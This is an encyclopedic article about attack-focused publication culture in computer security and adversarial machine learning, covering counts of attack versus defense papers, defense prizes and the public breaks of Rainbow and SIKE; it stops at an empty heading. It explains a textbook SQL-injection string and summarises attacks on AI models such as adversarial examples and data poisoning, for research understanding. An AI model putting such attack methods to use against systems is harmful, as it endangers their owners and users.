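# Attack-focused publication culture in computer security and adversarial machine learning

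## Background: breaking, defending and how researchers earn standing

Computer security is the branch of computer science that studies how to keep systems trustworthy when someone is trying to misuse them. Some researchers build protections such as ciphers, firewalls and safer programming languages. Others attack systems, often ones their colleagues designed, and publish what they find. A *break* is a demonstration that a system lacks a security property its makers claimed. Security researchers have long treated a good break as an achievement in its own right. Researchers in adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on AI models and defenses against them, adopted this attitude in the 2010s. People in both fields disagree about whether it has made the systems in everyday use safer.

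### A login form and its attacker

Take an online shop with a login form. A customer types a name and a password, and the shop's program pastes both into a query for its database. In SQL, the language of most such databases, the condition in the query looks like this:

`name = 'alice' AND password = 'rosebud'`

The programmer assumed that whatever is typed in the name box is a name. Suppose an attacker types `alice' -- `. The quotation mark ends the name early, and the two dashes turn the rest of the line into a comment, which the database skips. The condition is now just `name = 'alice'`, with no password check, so the attacker gets into Alice's account.

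The flaw in the program is a *vulnerability* because an attacker can use it to violate the system's security. The typed string is an *exploit*, the means of using the vulnerability. A researcher who types the string only to show the shop's owner that the danger is real has produced a *proof of concept*. The owner can then ship a *patch*, a change to the software that removes the known vulnerability. The usual patch here makes the program send the name and password to the database separately from the command, so the database never treats them as part of the command. The owner could also ban every programming tool that allows anyone to paste input into a command. This would be *defense by construction*, because the whole class of vulnerability could no longer arise and nobody would need to hunt for instances.

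How secure the shop is depends on the attacker its owner has in mind. A *threat model* is a description of what the attacker knows, can do and wants. In a reasonable one for the login form, the attacker is a stranger on the internet who knows how the form works, can type anything into it, cannot touch the server and wants another customer's account. A thief who bribes an employee falls outside that model. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier (1999) made the same point in *Security in the Real World* with the example of a group of art thieves in California who got into houses by cutting through the walls with a chainsaw, which sound doors and windows would not prevent.

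### Why one counterexample is enough

The shop's owner claims that nobody can enter an account through the form without its password. This is a *worst-case claim*, meaning that it covers every input or attacker the threat model allows. A single successful attack within the threat model refutes it. The string above is such an attack, so the claim is false even though millions of honest logins went well.

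Most engineering claims are easier to establish than security claims because they concern ordinary conditions and random faults. Schneier describes a security engineer as facing an opponent who picks the most damaging fault, triggers it at the worst possible moment and keeps trying until the protection fails. Ordinary testing is little help against such an opponent. A thousand volunteers can find out in a month whether a program encrypts and decrypts files, but learn almost nothing about whether the encryption is secure.

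Cormac Herley (2016) argued in *Unfalsifiability of security claims* that an observation can show that a system is insecure, but no observation can show that an arbitrary system is secure. A successful attack is therefore a definite result, while a failed one may mean either that the system is secure or that the attackers lacked skill or time.

Mathematical proof can help because a single proof can cover infinitely many attacks, but it covers them only under its assumptions. *SoK* (2024), a survey of guarantees in software security, gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel for which researchers had formally proved that information flows through its storage channels only as its security policy permits. Five years later, researchers discovered Spectre, an attack that extracts secrets through a side effect of how the processor works, and it violated the proved property. Schneier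 had described this tactic in 1999, saying that he would attack a valid proof's assumptions rather than its logic.

### Kerckhoffs and the duty to break

Respect for breakers goes back to cryptography. In January 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second was that the system must not depend on secrecy and must be able to fall into enemy hands without harm. In *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, Petitcolas (2023) gives the modern form, which is that security must lie only in the choice of key and designers should consider everything else public knowledge. The original reason was practical, since an army that issues codebooks and cipher machines to many officers may lose one in any engagement, but it can replace a key.

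The article also attacked the ciphers of its day. Kerckhoffs recounted that during the Russo-Turkish war, an enciphered dispatch reached the French war ministry on a Sunday, when the official who handled ciphers was away. The minister asked a staff officer to try reading it without the key, and the officer succeeded within a few hours. Kerckhoffs said he was stupefied that professors recommended wartime ciphers that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour, and blamed this partly on the lack of serious work on codebreaking. He then did some of that work himself, and insisted that exposing the weaknesses did not make him a bad citizen. In *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, Gantmann and Akhawe call his treatment of the ciphers "a prototypical attack paper in style and substance".

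Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* made the same assumption part of cryptographic theory in 1949. Shannon assumed that the enemy knows the system and lacks only the key, and defended this as "pessimistic and hence safe, but in the long run realistic". As Petitcolas points out, the principle is that designers should treat the method as public while they create it. It does not require them to publish it. But a designer who already assumes the enemy will learn the method loses little by publishing it, and gains the chance to have other experts attack it.

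This leads easily to the view that a design earns trust by surviving expert attack. In a *Crypto-Gram* memo to amateur cipher designers, Schneier (1998) wrote that anyone can create an algorithm that he himself cannot break. It is hard to create one that nobody else can break after years of analysis, and the only way to show that is to have the best cryptographers spend those years on it. They are busy and choose targets that are interesting or likely to yield publishable results, so they rarely choose an unknown's cipher. He advised amateurs to start by breaking other people's ciphers and publishing the breaks, which most conferences would accept from a newcomer. Nobody would take their own designs seriously until they had done so.

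Breaking other people's designs thus became a way to test them and to earn credibility as a designer. In *Schneier's Law*, Schneier later extended the rule from ciphers to all security systems, writing that anyone who vouches for one should first "show me what you've broken". A reader replied with a story from Phil Zimmermann, who wrote the email encryption program PGP. Zimmermann recalled that Brian Snow, a senior cryptographer at the US National Security Agency, had said he would never trust an encryption algorithm from someone who had not first spent a lot of time cracking codes.

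The test is meaningful only if capable people try hard to break the design. In *Why the Worst Cryptography is in the Systems that Pass Initial Analysis*, Schneier describes a client without cryptographic training who insisted on designing his own algorithm. Schneier's firm broke it in a day, the client repaired it, and the firm broke the new version in two days. Schneier worried more about weak designs that survive a short first review, because in most cases nobody looks at them again.

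### Where a break earns credit

Hacker conferences are one place where researchers earn standing by breaking systems. The best-known conferences are DEF CON and its more corporate companion, Black Hat, both created by Jeff Moss and held each summer in Las Vegas. Black Hat (2017) counted more than 17,000 attendees in its twentieth year. The talks that draw attention are typically live demonstrations that an unauthorized person can control a familiar device, such as a car or an insulin pump.

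Pwn2Own is a contest that awards prize money for demonstrating exploits against current products in front of judges within a time limit. The organizer, the Zero Day Initiative, then passes the details to the manufacturers. The October 2026 edition in Cork attracted more than 60 entries (Zero Day Initiative, *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, 2026). Contestants earned $1,262,000 for 98 different zero-day vulnerabilities, which are flaws that the manufacturers did not yet know about (Gibson, *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own*, 2026). The targets ranged from printers and smart home devices to AI coding agents. Exploits for one phone, the Google Pixel 10, earned $560,000 of the total (Kovacs, *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own*, 2026).

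Academic researchers seek credit through publications instead. Computer scientists publish mainly at peer-reviewed conferences, and in security four of these matter most for a career: the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy (IEEE S&P), USENIX Security, the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), and the Network and Distributed System Security Symposium (NDSS). All four accept *attack papers*, whose main contribution is a way to exploit a weakness, and *defense papers*, whose main contribution is a way to prevent, detect, limit or rule out exploitation. In a typical attack paper, as Youqian Zhang (2026) describes it in *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, a key assumption behind a trusted, deployed system fails, and the paper exposes a weakness that nobody had recognized. Researchers aren't paid for the paper, but it counts toward a doctorate,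 a job or a promotion.

### The younger field

Adversarial machine learning inherited these venues and much of their outlook. Its founding result for modern neural networks came in 2014, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that such networks are vulnerable to *adversarial examples*, inputs changed slightly and deliberately to make a model give a wrong output. For example, a model might label an altered photograph of a cat as a dog, even though a person still sees a cat. Zhang notes that attackers can also work in the physical world, using stickers or camouflage-like patterns to change what a vision system reports.

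Defenses against such inputs are either heuristic or certified. A *heuristic defense* has been tested against known attacks but has not been proven to work, so a better attack may defeat it. A *certified defense* comes with a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change the output. For an image *x*, a classifier *f* and a limit ε on the size of the change, the proof shows that *f*(*x* + δ) = *f*(*x*) for every change δ no larger than ε. The proof does not cover larger changes or changes of another kind.

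Adversarial machine learning was a small field for its reputation. By some counts, it made up less than 1 percent of academic AI research, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023), a report that grew out of an expert workshop. The report also found that the work focused heavily on a few types of attack, such as adversarial examples, that might not resemble what real attackers would do.

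### Two rival claims

Supporters of breaking systems argue that it exposes false security and forces people to fix things. The "full disclosure" movement of the 1990s made this argument most sharply, and its members announced flaws in public, sometimes with a working exploit. Marcus Ranum, a firewall designer who opposed the movement, summarized its reasoning in ;login:'s *The Network Police Blotter* (2000). They argued that publishing the details teaches everyone to avoid similar bugs, that publicity forces the vendor to issue a patch, and that a circulating exploit forces users to install it. They also argued that the public should know about flaws because criminals may already know, and that administrators need the tools to test their own systems. A later blog post, Errata Security's *Why the "Pentrate and Patch" idea is not only great* (2008), called attacking systems and fixing the flaws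 found "essential". The corresponding argument in AI security is that a field must learn how its systems fail before it can defend them, and that defenses built too early may be weak or misleading. Zhang considers this argument strong but doesn't fully accept it.

The opposing claim is that the habit rewards easy negative results and leaves useful, imperfect defenses unbuilt. Ranum ended his column with a plea to those who publish exploits to feed their egos: "If you want to show people how smart you are, write a better firewall". In a 2005 essay he listed "Hacking is Cool" among the six dumbest ideas in computer security. He argued that giving hackers stock options and buying their books encourages hacking, in a passage quoted by a reader of Schneier (2005), *Marcus Ranum's "The Six Dumbest Ideas in Computer Security"*.

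Alex Stamos, then Facebook's chief security officer, also made this complaint at Black Hat, a conference known for attack research. His opening keynote in 2017 was about refocusing the community on defense. "We have perfected the art of finding problems without fixing real world issues," he said, as quoted in the BBC report *Facebook calls for a more people-centric security industry*. He thought the industry paid too much attention to technically complex "stunt" hacks and too little to the harm that ordinary people suffer.

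Zhang argues that the AI security literature has a surplus of attack papers partly because defenses are harder to establish: "defensive claims are implicitly universal, whereas attack claims need only be existential". An attack succeeds if it breaks one version of one model under favorable conditions. Reviewers expect a defense to work across many models and datasets, and against attackers who adapt to it, without making the model slower or less accurate. Zhang wants better rewards for defense but does not want fewer attacks published.

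### What would count as evidence

Since no observation can establish that a system is secure, evidence for either claim has to come from indirect outcomes. The clearest is a fix that a vendor ships after a break, although a patch protects only those who install it. Ranum cited a survey by the security researcher Dan Farmer in which more than 60 percent of internet sites were running web servers with documented holes. The person who publicized a flaw also deserves little credit for the fix if the vendor was about to repair it anyway.

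A more lasting outcome is the disappearance of a whole class of vulnerability. Ranum's example of a class that persisted was the buffer overrun, in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, letting an attacker overwrite adjacent memory. The Morris worm spread across the internet in 1988 by exploiting one. Twelve years later, overruns still accounted for a huge number of the exploits in use, although a count of the many individual patches would have suggested steady progress.

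The last outcome is that an attack takes more money, time or skill. Schneier said of tamperproof hardware that nobody can make tampering impossible, but a manufacturer can make it harder. Evidence of this outcome is the hardest to collect, and it is also where the two claims differ most. Suppose the online shop locks an account for an hour after every ten wrong passwords. An attacker who needs a million guesses at one account now needs more than eleven years. A researcher can still break the scheme in an afternoon by trying the most common password on every account, which makes the claim that the lock stops password guessing false. But a customer with an uncommon password is still better off with the lock.

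## What gets published: counts of attack and defense papers

If respect for breaking systems has drawn effort away from defense, more papers should be published on attacks than on defenses. In May 2026 Zhang tested this for AI security by counting papers, and found 644 about attacks and 518 about defenses. The size of the surplus depends heavily on which papers are counted, and researchers disagree about whether a surplus is a problem.

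### A count of 1,162 papers

Zhang took 16 "systematization of knowledge" papers, which are surveys that organize the research on a fairly mature topic, and labeled the works in their bibliographies as attack or defense papers. Zhang excluded surveys, datasets and papers without a dominant contribution, and counted each paper once even if several surveys cited it. Zhang found 1.24 attack papers for every defense paper.

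Most of the surplus came from security venues, which published 189 of the attack papers and only 90 of the defense papers, a ratio of 2.10 to 1. AI venues were much closer to parity, at 332 to 297, or 1.12 to 1. Among preprints and papers from other venues, defenses were slightly ahead, by 131 to 123. The ratios for single conferences vary more widely:

| Conference | Field | Attack papers per defense paper |
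|---|---|---|
| USENIX Security | Security | 3.50 |
| IEEE S&P | Security | 3.00 |
| NDSS | Security | 2.33 |
| ACM CCS | Security | 1.95 |
| ICLR | General AI | 0.95 |
| ICML | General AI | 0.84 |
| NeurIPS | General AI | 0.82 |
| AAAI | General AI | 0.71 |
| CVPR | Computer vision | 4.64 |
| ICCV | Computer vision | 10.00 |
| ECCV | Computer vision | 17.00 |

All four security conferences lean toward attack papers, so Zhang suspects a norm across the field rather than one reviewing committee's taste. The vision conferences probably lean toward attacks because of adversarial examples, where few defenses stayed credible for long. However, the highest ratios may be based on very few papers. A ratio of 17 could mean 17 attack papers and one defense paper, and a second defense paper would halve it.

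Attack and defense papers were about equally rare until 2015. Attack papers outnumbered defense papers from around 2016 onward, with the widest gap in 2021. The gap narrows after 2022, but Zhang does not read this as a change in the field, because surveys take time to write and so cite few recent papers.

Zhang's count also included 21 other surveys, on subjects such as deepfakes, speech recognition and language models. The 15 that yielded a ratio averaged 2.15 attack papers per defense paper.

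### How much depends on the choice of surveys

Before duplicates are removed, the 16 bibliographies contain 787 attack citations and 563 defense citations. One survey, about attacks on models that the attacker can query but not inspect, supplies 172 of the attack citations and only 5 of the defense citations. Without it, the totals are 615 to 558, or 1.10 to 1. Another survey, about certified defenses, supplies 19 attack citations and 162 defense citations. Without both surveys, the totals are 596 to 396, or 1.51 to 1. Attack citations outnumber defense citations in all three counts, but the size of the surplus depends heavily on whether these two surveys are included.

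The finding that attacks outnumber defenses is more reliable than the size of the gap, since it holds in 12 of the 16 bibliographies according to the paper's appendix (its text gives 11). Still, whether a survey cites more attacks or defenses depends largely on its topic. Zhang points out that defense-heavy surveys tend to be about a particular defense, such as differential privacy, which adds random noise to protect the people in a dataset. But the five most attack-heavy surveys are likewise about particular kinds of attack, so the total partly reflects which topics survey writers chose.

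Some labels are also open to dispute. One of those five surveys covers tools that help people evade facial recognition. Zhang counts the tools as attacks because they work by defeating a system, but someone who uses one to avoid surveillance would call it a defense. Under this labeling, the survey adds 48 attack papers and 13 defense papers.

The 2.15 average for the further surveys exaggerates the imbalance because it is an average of ratios. If one survey cites twice as many attacks as defenses and another of the same size cites twice as many defenses as attacks, the two are balanced overall, but their ratios, 2 and 0.5, average 1.25. In total, the 15 surveys contain 627 attack papers and 374 defense papers, or 1.68 to 1. The appendix also lists a survey with 14 attack papers and 68 defense papers but gives no ratio for it. Including it lowers the overall ratio to 1.45 to 1.

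More basically, citation counts show what survey writers chose to cite, not everything that researchers produced. They also miss work that companies keep secret. Zhang quotes a survey of model theft by Nayan and colleagues, who were "not aware of industry defense solutions" for several kinds of attack. Because companies have good reason to keep their protections secret and outsiders who get past them have good reason to publish, the literature could be short of defenses even if deployed systems are not.

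### Security conferences as a whole

A much larger count suggests the opposite. For *Who Shares What?*, Walter, Sauerwein and Woods (2026) collected 9,728 abstracts from ten academic and industry conferences held between 2014 and 2022, and had a language model label each as offensive, defensive or neutral. Defensive work outnumbered offensive work at every conference except DEF CON, where 64 percent of talks were offensive and 15 percent defensive. The other nine include the four academic conferences where AI security work leans toward attacks.

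Both findings can be true, since AI security was only a part of what those conferences published. The methods also differ. The language model, GPT-3.5, received only each paper's abstract and returned a one-word label, so it may have labeled some papers defensive because they present an attack as a step toward better protection. Its labels matched those of human annotators on 92.4 percent of a sample of 264. Older evidence also points to growth in defense work. *Benchmarking Crimes* (2018) found that the same four conferences published 16 papers in 2010 and 34 in 2015 on defenses whose running speed matters in practice.

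Practitioners may not hear about defense papers even when many are published. Walter and colleagues found that only 5 percent of academic authors also spoke at an industry or insurance conference. Defensive talks focused on protective technology and on detecting and responding to attacks. Maintenance, which keeps existing protections working, was the least covered defensive topic.

### Why attacks may be easier to publish

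Zhang uses federated learning to illustrate the stricter standard for defenses. In federated learning, many devices train a shared model by sending in updates instead of their data. Some attacks can reconstruct the private data from an update, and they are often strongest when the device computed the update from a single example. Researchers can publish an attack that succeeds under that favorable condition, but a defense has to work under broader and more realistic conditions.

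Novelty is also easier to show for an attack, because each new model is a new target. After the GPT models appeared, researchers published a surge of papers on membership inference, the task of working out whether a given text was in a model's training data. Many of these papers relied on flawed tests, according to Meeus and colleagues, whom Zhang cites. Someone proposing a defense may have to show both that it works and that it does no harm elsewhere, since a defense against one threat can weaken protection against another.

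Defenses can also be harder to engineer than attacks. A university laboratory can copy a neural network by physically measuring the chip that runs it, using fairly accessible equipment. Preventing this may require a redesigned chip, which only a manufacturer can put into products. Zhang concludes that academics are better placed to show that a system is vulnerable than to build and maintain its protection.

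Other researchers have made similar complaints about reviewing. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) describes a double standard in which a defense must withstand known and future attacks, or at least be too complicated for a reviewer to find the flaw, while an attack paper needs only a vague account of how anyone would carry out the attack on a real system. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) discuss the gap between academic and real attacks in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, whose title refers to the calculus behind many academic attacks.

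In a post for SIGARCH, the computer architecture group of the Association for Computing Machinery, Columbia University computer scientist Simha Sethumadhavan answered the harshest reviewers by inventing one, "Rev. B", who rejects any defense that the strongest attacker could beat. Sethumadhavan replies that people build houses to keep out petty thieves, not to survive a nuclear attack. Simple attacks remain common after someone invents a better one, because sophisticated attacks are hard to engineer and often fail. The exception is an advanced attack that someone has automated and shown to work on a large class of systems. Rev. B also rejects defenses that raise false alarms, although spam filters and credit card fraud detection are useful despite them.

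It is unclear how common such reviewers are. Sethumadhavan had served on nearly twenty program committees and had met only "shades" of Rev. B. Reviewers can also be too lenient with defenses. Carlini (2024), in *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, showed that changing one line of a defense's evaluation code reduced the protected model's accuracy to zero. The best test of reviewer bias would be to compare acceptance rates for attack and defense submissions. This comparison isn't possible with Zhang's data, so the surplus might arise because more people write attack papers.

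### What an attack paper can contribute

In *The Research Value of Publishing Attacks*, a column in Communications of the ACM, David Basin and Srdjan Capkun accept that some of the enthusiasm for attacks has little to do with science. "Fear sells!" they wrote, adding that headlines help with conference attendance and tenure cases. Bugs are also so common that showing a familiar kind of flaw in another product teaches researchers little. One analysis of well-managed open-source projects found 16,884 defects in about 37.5 million lines of code.

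Basin and Capkun argue that the best reason to study attacks is that they can correct the threat model. In 1978 Needham and Schroeder published a protocol that lets two parties confirm each other's identity over a network on which an attacker can eavesdrop and forge messages. Eighteen years later, Gavin Lowe found an attack by a legitimate participant. If Alice starts a session with a dishonest user, that user can pass her replies on to Bob and convince him that he is talking to Alice. Protocol designers then began to include dishonest insiders in their threat models, which improved protocols well beyond the one Lowe broke.

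An attack can also get a neglected defense into use. In an earlier SIGARCH post, Sethumadhavan and Adrian Tang recalled that in 2015 their group showed how a web page could spy on a computer through side effects of its processor's activity. Several major browsers then added protections, using an approach that a 2012 research paper had suggested. Attack research evidently did not carry the same prestige in every field. The two wrote the post because they saw a "distaste towards attack papers" among computer architects, some of whom doubted that finding a bug was computer science.

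Zhang answers the argument that a young field must study attacks first by noting that researchers have spent years mapping adversarial examples, membership inference and model theft, and that the gap between attack and defense papers widened as the field grew. The first point is stronger than the second, because a wider gap is weak evidence that attacks made up a growing share of papers. If the number of each kind doubles, the gap doubles too, but the shares stay the same.

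### Arkin's appeal to researchers

The debate is older than AI security. In a February 2012 talk in Cancún, Brad Arkin, Adobe's head of product security, told security researchers to "work on defense," according to Threatpost's *How Offensive Research Drives Down the Cost of Attacks*. Arkin thought that criminals who are after money cannot afford original research, so they adapt what legitimate researchers publish. He said that Adobe saw its biggest jump in exploits right after the release of a module for Metasploit, a toolkit of ready-made exploits. Adobe's aim, according to Dark Reading's *Adobe Calls For Defensive Approach In Security Research* (2012), was to make exploits expensive to write rather than to fix every vulnerability.

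Zhang worries that attack research gets too much of the credit. Arkin went further and believed that some of it directly helped criminals.

The talk drew sharp replies. Rothman (2012), in *Disclosure Clouded By Obscurity*, treated it as part of an old fight over disclosure and complained that "some vendors still don't get it". ACROS Security's *Should We Be Focusing On Vulnerabilities Or Exploits?* (2012) suggested in its subtitle that the answer might be both. Threatpost's *An End to Offensive Security Research?* recalled that large software companies had once refused to deal with people who reported flaws, and that the resulting fight led many of them to set up formal response teams. It also noted that many attackers don't need new research, since millions of machines still have old, unpatched vulnerabilities.

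Arkin's Metasploit observation is reasonable evidence that criminals use exploits once someone has packaged them, but it is weaker evidence about papers that explain a weakness without supplying a working tool. Arkin also had a stake in the matter because his company had to respond to the attacks. Offensive research had also trained some of the best defenders. Threatpost reported that Microsoft had hired Matt Miller and Ken Johnson, both known for getting around Windows protections, to work on defensive techniques.

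### Prizes for defense

In August 2011 Microsoft announced the BlueHat Prize, worth more than $250,000, for new ways to stop attackers from exploiting memory errors. The company received 20 entries and based 40 percent of the score on impact, 30 percent on practicality and 30 percent on how hard the defense would be to bypass (Microsoft, 2012). Arkin praised the contest for rewarding defenses against whole classes of attack.

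All three BlueHat Prize finalists designed defenses against return-oriented programming, a technique in which an attacker chains together short pieces of harmless code already in a system to do something malicious. According to Microsoft's *Announcing the BlueHat Prize winners!* (2012), Vasilis Pappas won $200,000 for kBouncer, which used common hardware features to detect abnormal jumps between pieces of code. Ivan Fratric won $50,000 for ROPGuard, which checked for signs of such an attack when a program called certain functions. Jared DeMott received a $10,000 prize for a tool that checked where a program's return instructions led.

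Fratric's idea reached users first. Within a year of launching the contest, Microsoft (2012) included defenses inspired by it in a preview of EMET, a free security tool for Windows. This bears on another objection Zhang discusses, that the field is short of engineering to turn existing defenses into products rather than short of defense papers. ROPGuard reached users quickly because Microsoft both ran the contest and controlled the product, and most academics have no such partner. Zhang accepts that deployment is part of the problem but argues that privately developed protections do not add to the field's shared knowledge.

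Researchers soon broke the winning ideas. In *ROP is Still Dangerous*, Carlini and Wagner (2014) defeated kBouncer, and others found ways around ROPGuard and EMET. Threatpost later wrote that published bypasses had hastened the end of EMET, which Microsoft had meant only as a stopgap. Microsoft set the end of support for July 2018, but its *Moving Beyond EMET II* (2017) announced features that would bring all of EMET's security benefits into Windows itself. The prize therefore helped to develop protections that Microsoft thought worth keeping, even though researchers had found ways around them. Neither the bypasses nor Microsoft's adoption of the protections shows how many real attacks they stopped.

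Microsoft's next program paid more for attacks than for defenses. From June 2013 it offered up to $100,000 for a new way around its protections and up to $50,000 more for a defense against that technique, according to SecurityWeek. Threatpost reported that three HP researchers earned $125,000 in 2015, of which $25,000 was for the defense they proposed.

The Internet Defense Prize, which Facebook and USENIX created in 2014, has lasted longer. The first award, described in Facebook's *Internet Defense Prize* (2014), gave Johannes Dahse and Thorsten Holz $50,000 for a way to detect attacks that plant something harmful on a web server for later use. The money was meant to help them turn the work into a usable tool. By 2018 the total had grown to $200,000 a year. In *Facebook awards $200,000 to 2018 Internet Defense Prize winners*, Hooimeijer and Leontiadis (2018) called this a commitment to defensive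 research. Some of the winning work was plainly defensive. The 2016 prize went to a method for exchanging encryption keys that should resist quantum computers, and second place in 2018 went to a tool that helps programmers use encryption correctly.

In 2021, however, all three prizes went to papers that mainly exposed weaknesses. USENIX (2021) gave $100,000 to a study of how processors can be made to leak secrets from memory. Nicholas Carlini received $60,000 for showing that an attacker who controls as little as 0.1 percent of the unlabeled data used to train certain models can control their output. Another team received the remaining $40,000 for finding hundreds of thousands of internet addresses that attackers could use to flood a target with traffic. Candidates entered by submitting a paper to USENIX Security, which had the highest ratio of attacks to defenses of the four conferences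 in Zhang's count.

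## Public codebreaking in cryptography competitions

The strongest evidence that breaking systems improves security comes from cryptography. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has chosen several of the world's main encryption methods through open contests, in which designers publish their entries and anyone may try to break them. Attackers break many of the entries, and computers all over the world then use the winners.

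### How a contest works

One of these contests produced the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES. In 1997 NIST asked for designs to replace the US government's old cipher, whose keys were by then short enough to find by trying them all. NIST accepted fifteen designs in 1998, kept five in 1999, and in October 2000 chose Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen. Entrants spent those years attacking one another's ciphers. Schneier's team, whose own design was among the last five, published attacks on shortened versions of Rijndael.

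AES is a symmetric cipher, so both parties need the same secret key. Public-key cryptography lets strangers agree on such a key over an open network, and lets people sign messages. Common public-key methods depend on mathematical problems that a large quantum computer could solve, so in 2016 NIST called for "post-quantum" replacements. NIST's *Security (Evaluation Criteria)* lists security as the most important factor in the judging. In keeping with Kerckhoffs's principle, entrants published everything about their designs.

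Submitters also had to state how hard each version of a design was to break. Cryptographers measure this in bits. A scheme has *n* bits of security if the best known attack takes about 2ⁿ basic operations, so losing one bit halves the attacker's work and losing 20 divides it by about a million. NIST defined security levels by comparison with existing standards. A level 1 scheme must be at least as hard to break as AES with a 128-bit key, which NIST estimated would take 2¹⁴³ logic gate operations. Levels 3 and 5 correspond to AES with 192-bit and 256-bit keys.

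| Round | Began | Entries | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | December 2017 | 69 | 26 advanced |
| Second | January 2019 | 26 | 15 advanced |
| Third | July 2020 | 15 | 4 chosen, 4 kept for more study |
| Fourth | July 2022 | 4 | 1 chosen |

NIST also dropped entries for being slow or bulky, and some teams merged, so the table does not show how many designs attackers broke. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein, who had helped design several entries, reported that by November 2023 attackers had broken 48 percent of the 69 first-round entries, including 25 percent of those not broken during the first round (Bernstein, 2023). Those percentages work out to about 21 entries broken during the first round and 12 afterward. Bernstein counted an entry as broken if its smallest version was known to be easier to break than AES with a 128-bit key, so some of the "broken" designs would still take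 a great deal of computation to attack.

According to NIST's *Post-Quantum Cryptography Standardization*, NIST selected CRYSTALS-Kyber for agreeing on keys and CRYSTALS-Dilithium, FALCON and SPHINCS+ for signatures after the third round. In August 2024 it published Kyber, Dilithium and SPHINCS+ as standards, renamed ML-KEM, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. In March 2025 it chose HQC from the fourth round as a backup for Kyber.

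### Rainbow

Rainbow, which Jintai Ding and Dieter Schmidt proposed in 2005, was one of three signature schemes among the third-round finalists. A Rainbow public key is a list of quadratic equations in many unknowns, and signing a message means solving them. This is extremely hard in general, but the signer can do it easily by using a secret set of inputs for which every equation gives zero.

In early 2022 Ward Beullens of IBM Research in Zurich published *Breaking Rainbow Takes a Weekend on a Laptop*, which gave a faster way to find the hidden set. The attacker picks a random input *x* and computes *D*(*y*) = *P*(*x* + *y*) − *P*(*x*) − *P*(*y*), where *P* stands for the public equations. *D* is linear in *y*, so it is much easier to handle than *P*. About one time in 15, *D* is zero for some nonzero member of the hidden set. The attacker therefore looks for a nonzero input that makes both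 *D* and *P* zero, and picks a new *x* if there is none.

The linear equations eliminate most of the unknowns. In the smallest second-round version of Rainbow, the attacker starts with 64 quadratic equations in 96 unknowns and ends with 63 in 31. Beullens's laptop, using eight cores, needed 3 hours and 32 minutes for each guess. The attack takes 15 guesses on average, or about 53 hours. Once the attacker has one member of the hidden set, they can easily recover the rest of the secret key.

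The Rainbow team had slightly enlarged the scheme for the third round because attacks had improved. Beullens estimated that breaking the new smallest version would take 2⁸, or 256, times as much work, which is about a year and a half on the same laptop and less with more machines. NIST did not select Rainbow that July.

### SIKE

SIKE was a method for agreeing on keys, based on SIDH, a protocol that David Jao and Luca De Feo proposed in 2011. In July 2022, NIST kept SIKE as one of four entries for more study. At the end of that month, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru, of KU Leuven in Belgium, posted a complete break of it.

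SIKE uses elliptic curves, which are curves with equations such as *y*² = *x*³ + *x*, and maps between them called isogenies. One party, Bob, starts from a public curve, follows a secret path of isogenies and publishes the curve at the end. Nobody knows a fast way to find such a path from its two ends alone. But for the key exchange to work, Bob must also publish where the path sends two known points. Castryck and Decru showed in *An efficient key recovery attack on SIDH* that an attacker can use these two points to find the path.

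The attack relies on a theorem that Ernst Kani published in 1997. The attacker guesses a small piece of Bob's path and combines the curve it leads to with Bob's published curve into a two-dimensional object. The published points then determine a chain of further steps. If the guess is right, the chain ends in an object that splits into two curves, which almost never happens if the guess is wrong. The attacker can therefore confirm the secret one piece at a time.

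The first version of the attack broke SIKE at level 1 in about 62 minutes, according to results relayed to NIST's public forum (Doge Protocol, 2022, *Key recovery attack on SIDH*). It ran on a single core of an Intel Xeon processor (Computing, *Post-quantum cryptography candidate cracked in hours using simple CPU*). Level 5 took about 20 hours (Sutherland, 2022, *Castryck-Decru attack on SIKE SIDH*). With faster software, the final version took about ten minutes for level 1 and three and a quarter hours for level 5. The attack also solved a challenge for which Microsoft had offered $50,000.

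### Why the breaks were productive

The contest drew skilled attackers to designs they might otherwise have ignored. Beullens wrote that progress against Rainbow had seemed to level off after 2008, until its entry in the contest prompted more work. Schneier had complained in 1998 that the best codebreakers rarely look at ciphers by unknown designers. NIST gave them a short list of targets worth studying because everyone might soon depend on a winner.

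The exact claims made the results easy to judge. Castryck and Decru published their code, and within days NCC Group's *Implementing the Castryck-Decru SIDH Key Recovery Attack in SageMath* described a version that runs in free mathematical software. Nobody had to argue about whether the attack was realistic. Packet Storm's *Post Quantum Encryption Contender Is Taken Out By Single Core PC* quoted SIDH co-inventor Jao calling the attack "clearly a major blow to SIKE".

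Incomplete attacks were valuable too, because researchers could score them in bits instead of reporting only whether a scheme was broken. Earlier in the third round, Beullens had cut the security of Rainbow's smallest version by 20 bits, to 127. This was below NIST's figure of 143, but the Rainbow team replied that the scheme still met the requirement if one counted the memory the attack used. The 2022 attack lowered the score to 69 bits, which ended the dispute for the smallest version. At levels 3 and 5, the best attacks went from 177 to 157 bits and from 226 to 206, both still far from feasible.

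Measuring security in bits also made it possible to compare repairs. Beullens pointed out that Rainbow's level 3 version seemed strong enough to serve at level 1, but its signatures would be 2.5 times as large and its public keys 4.4 times as large. At that size Rainbow was less efficient than Oil and Vinegar, the older and simpler scheme it was built on. The new attacks did not seem to affect Oil and Vinegar, which made it a better option than a larger Rainbow. In 2026 NIST advanced nine designs to the third round of a further contest for signatures (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*). Four of them, UOV, MAYO, QR-UOV and SNOVA, belong to the Oil and Vinegar family.

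Many of the attackers also designed schemes. Beullens designed MAYO. De Feo, a co-inventor of SIDH, told Castryck and Decru how fast a variant of their attack would run. The designers of SQIsign, an isogeny scheme that the attack did not affect, later used the mathematics of the SIKE break to speed up their own design. People who both design and attack schemes know what a fair attack looks like and can use what it reveals.

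### What survival leaves open

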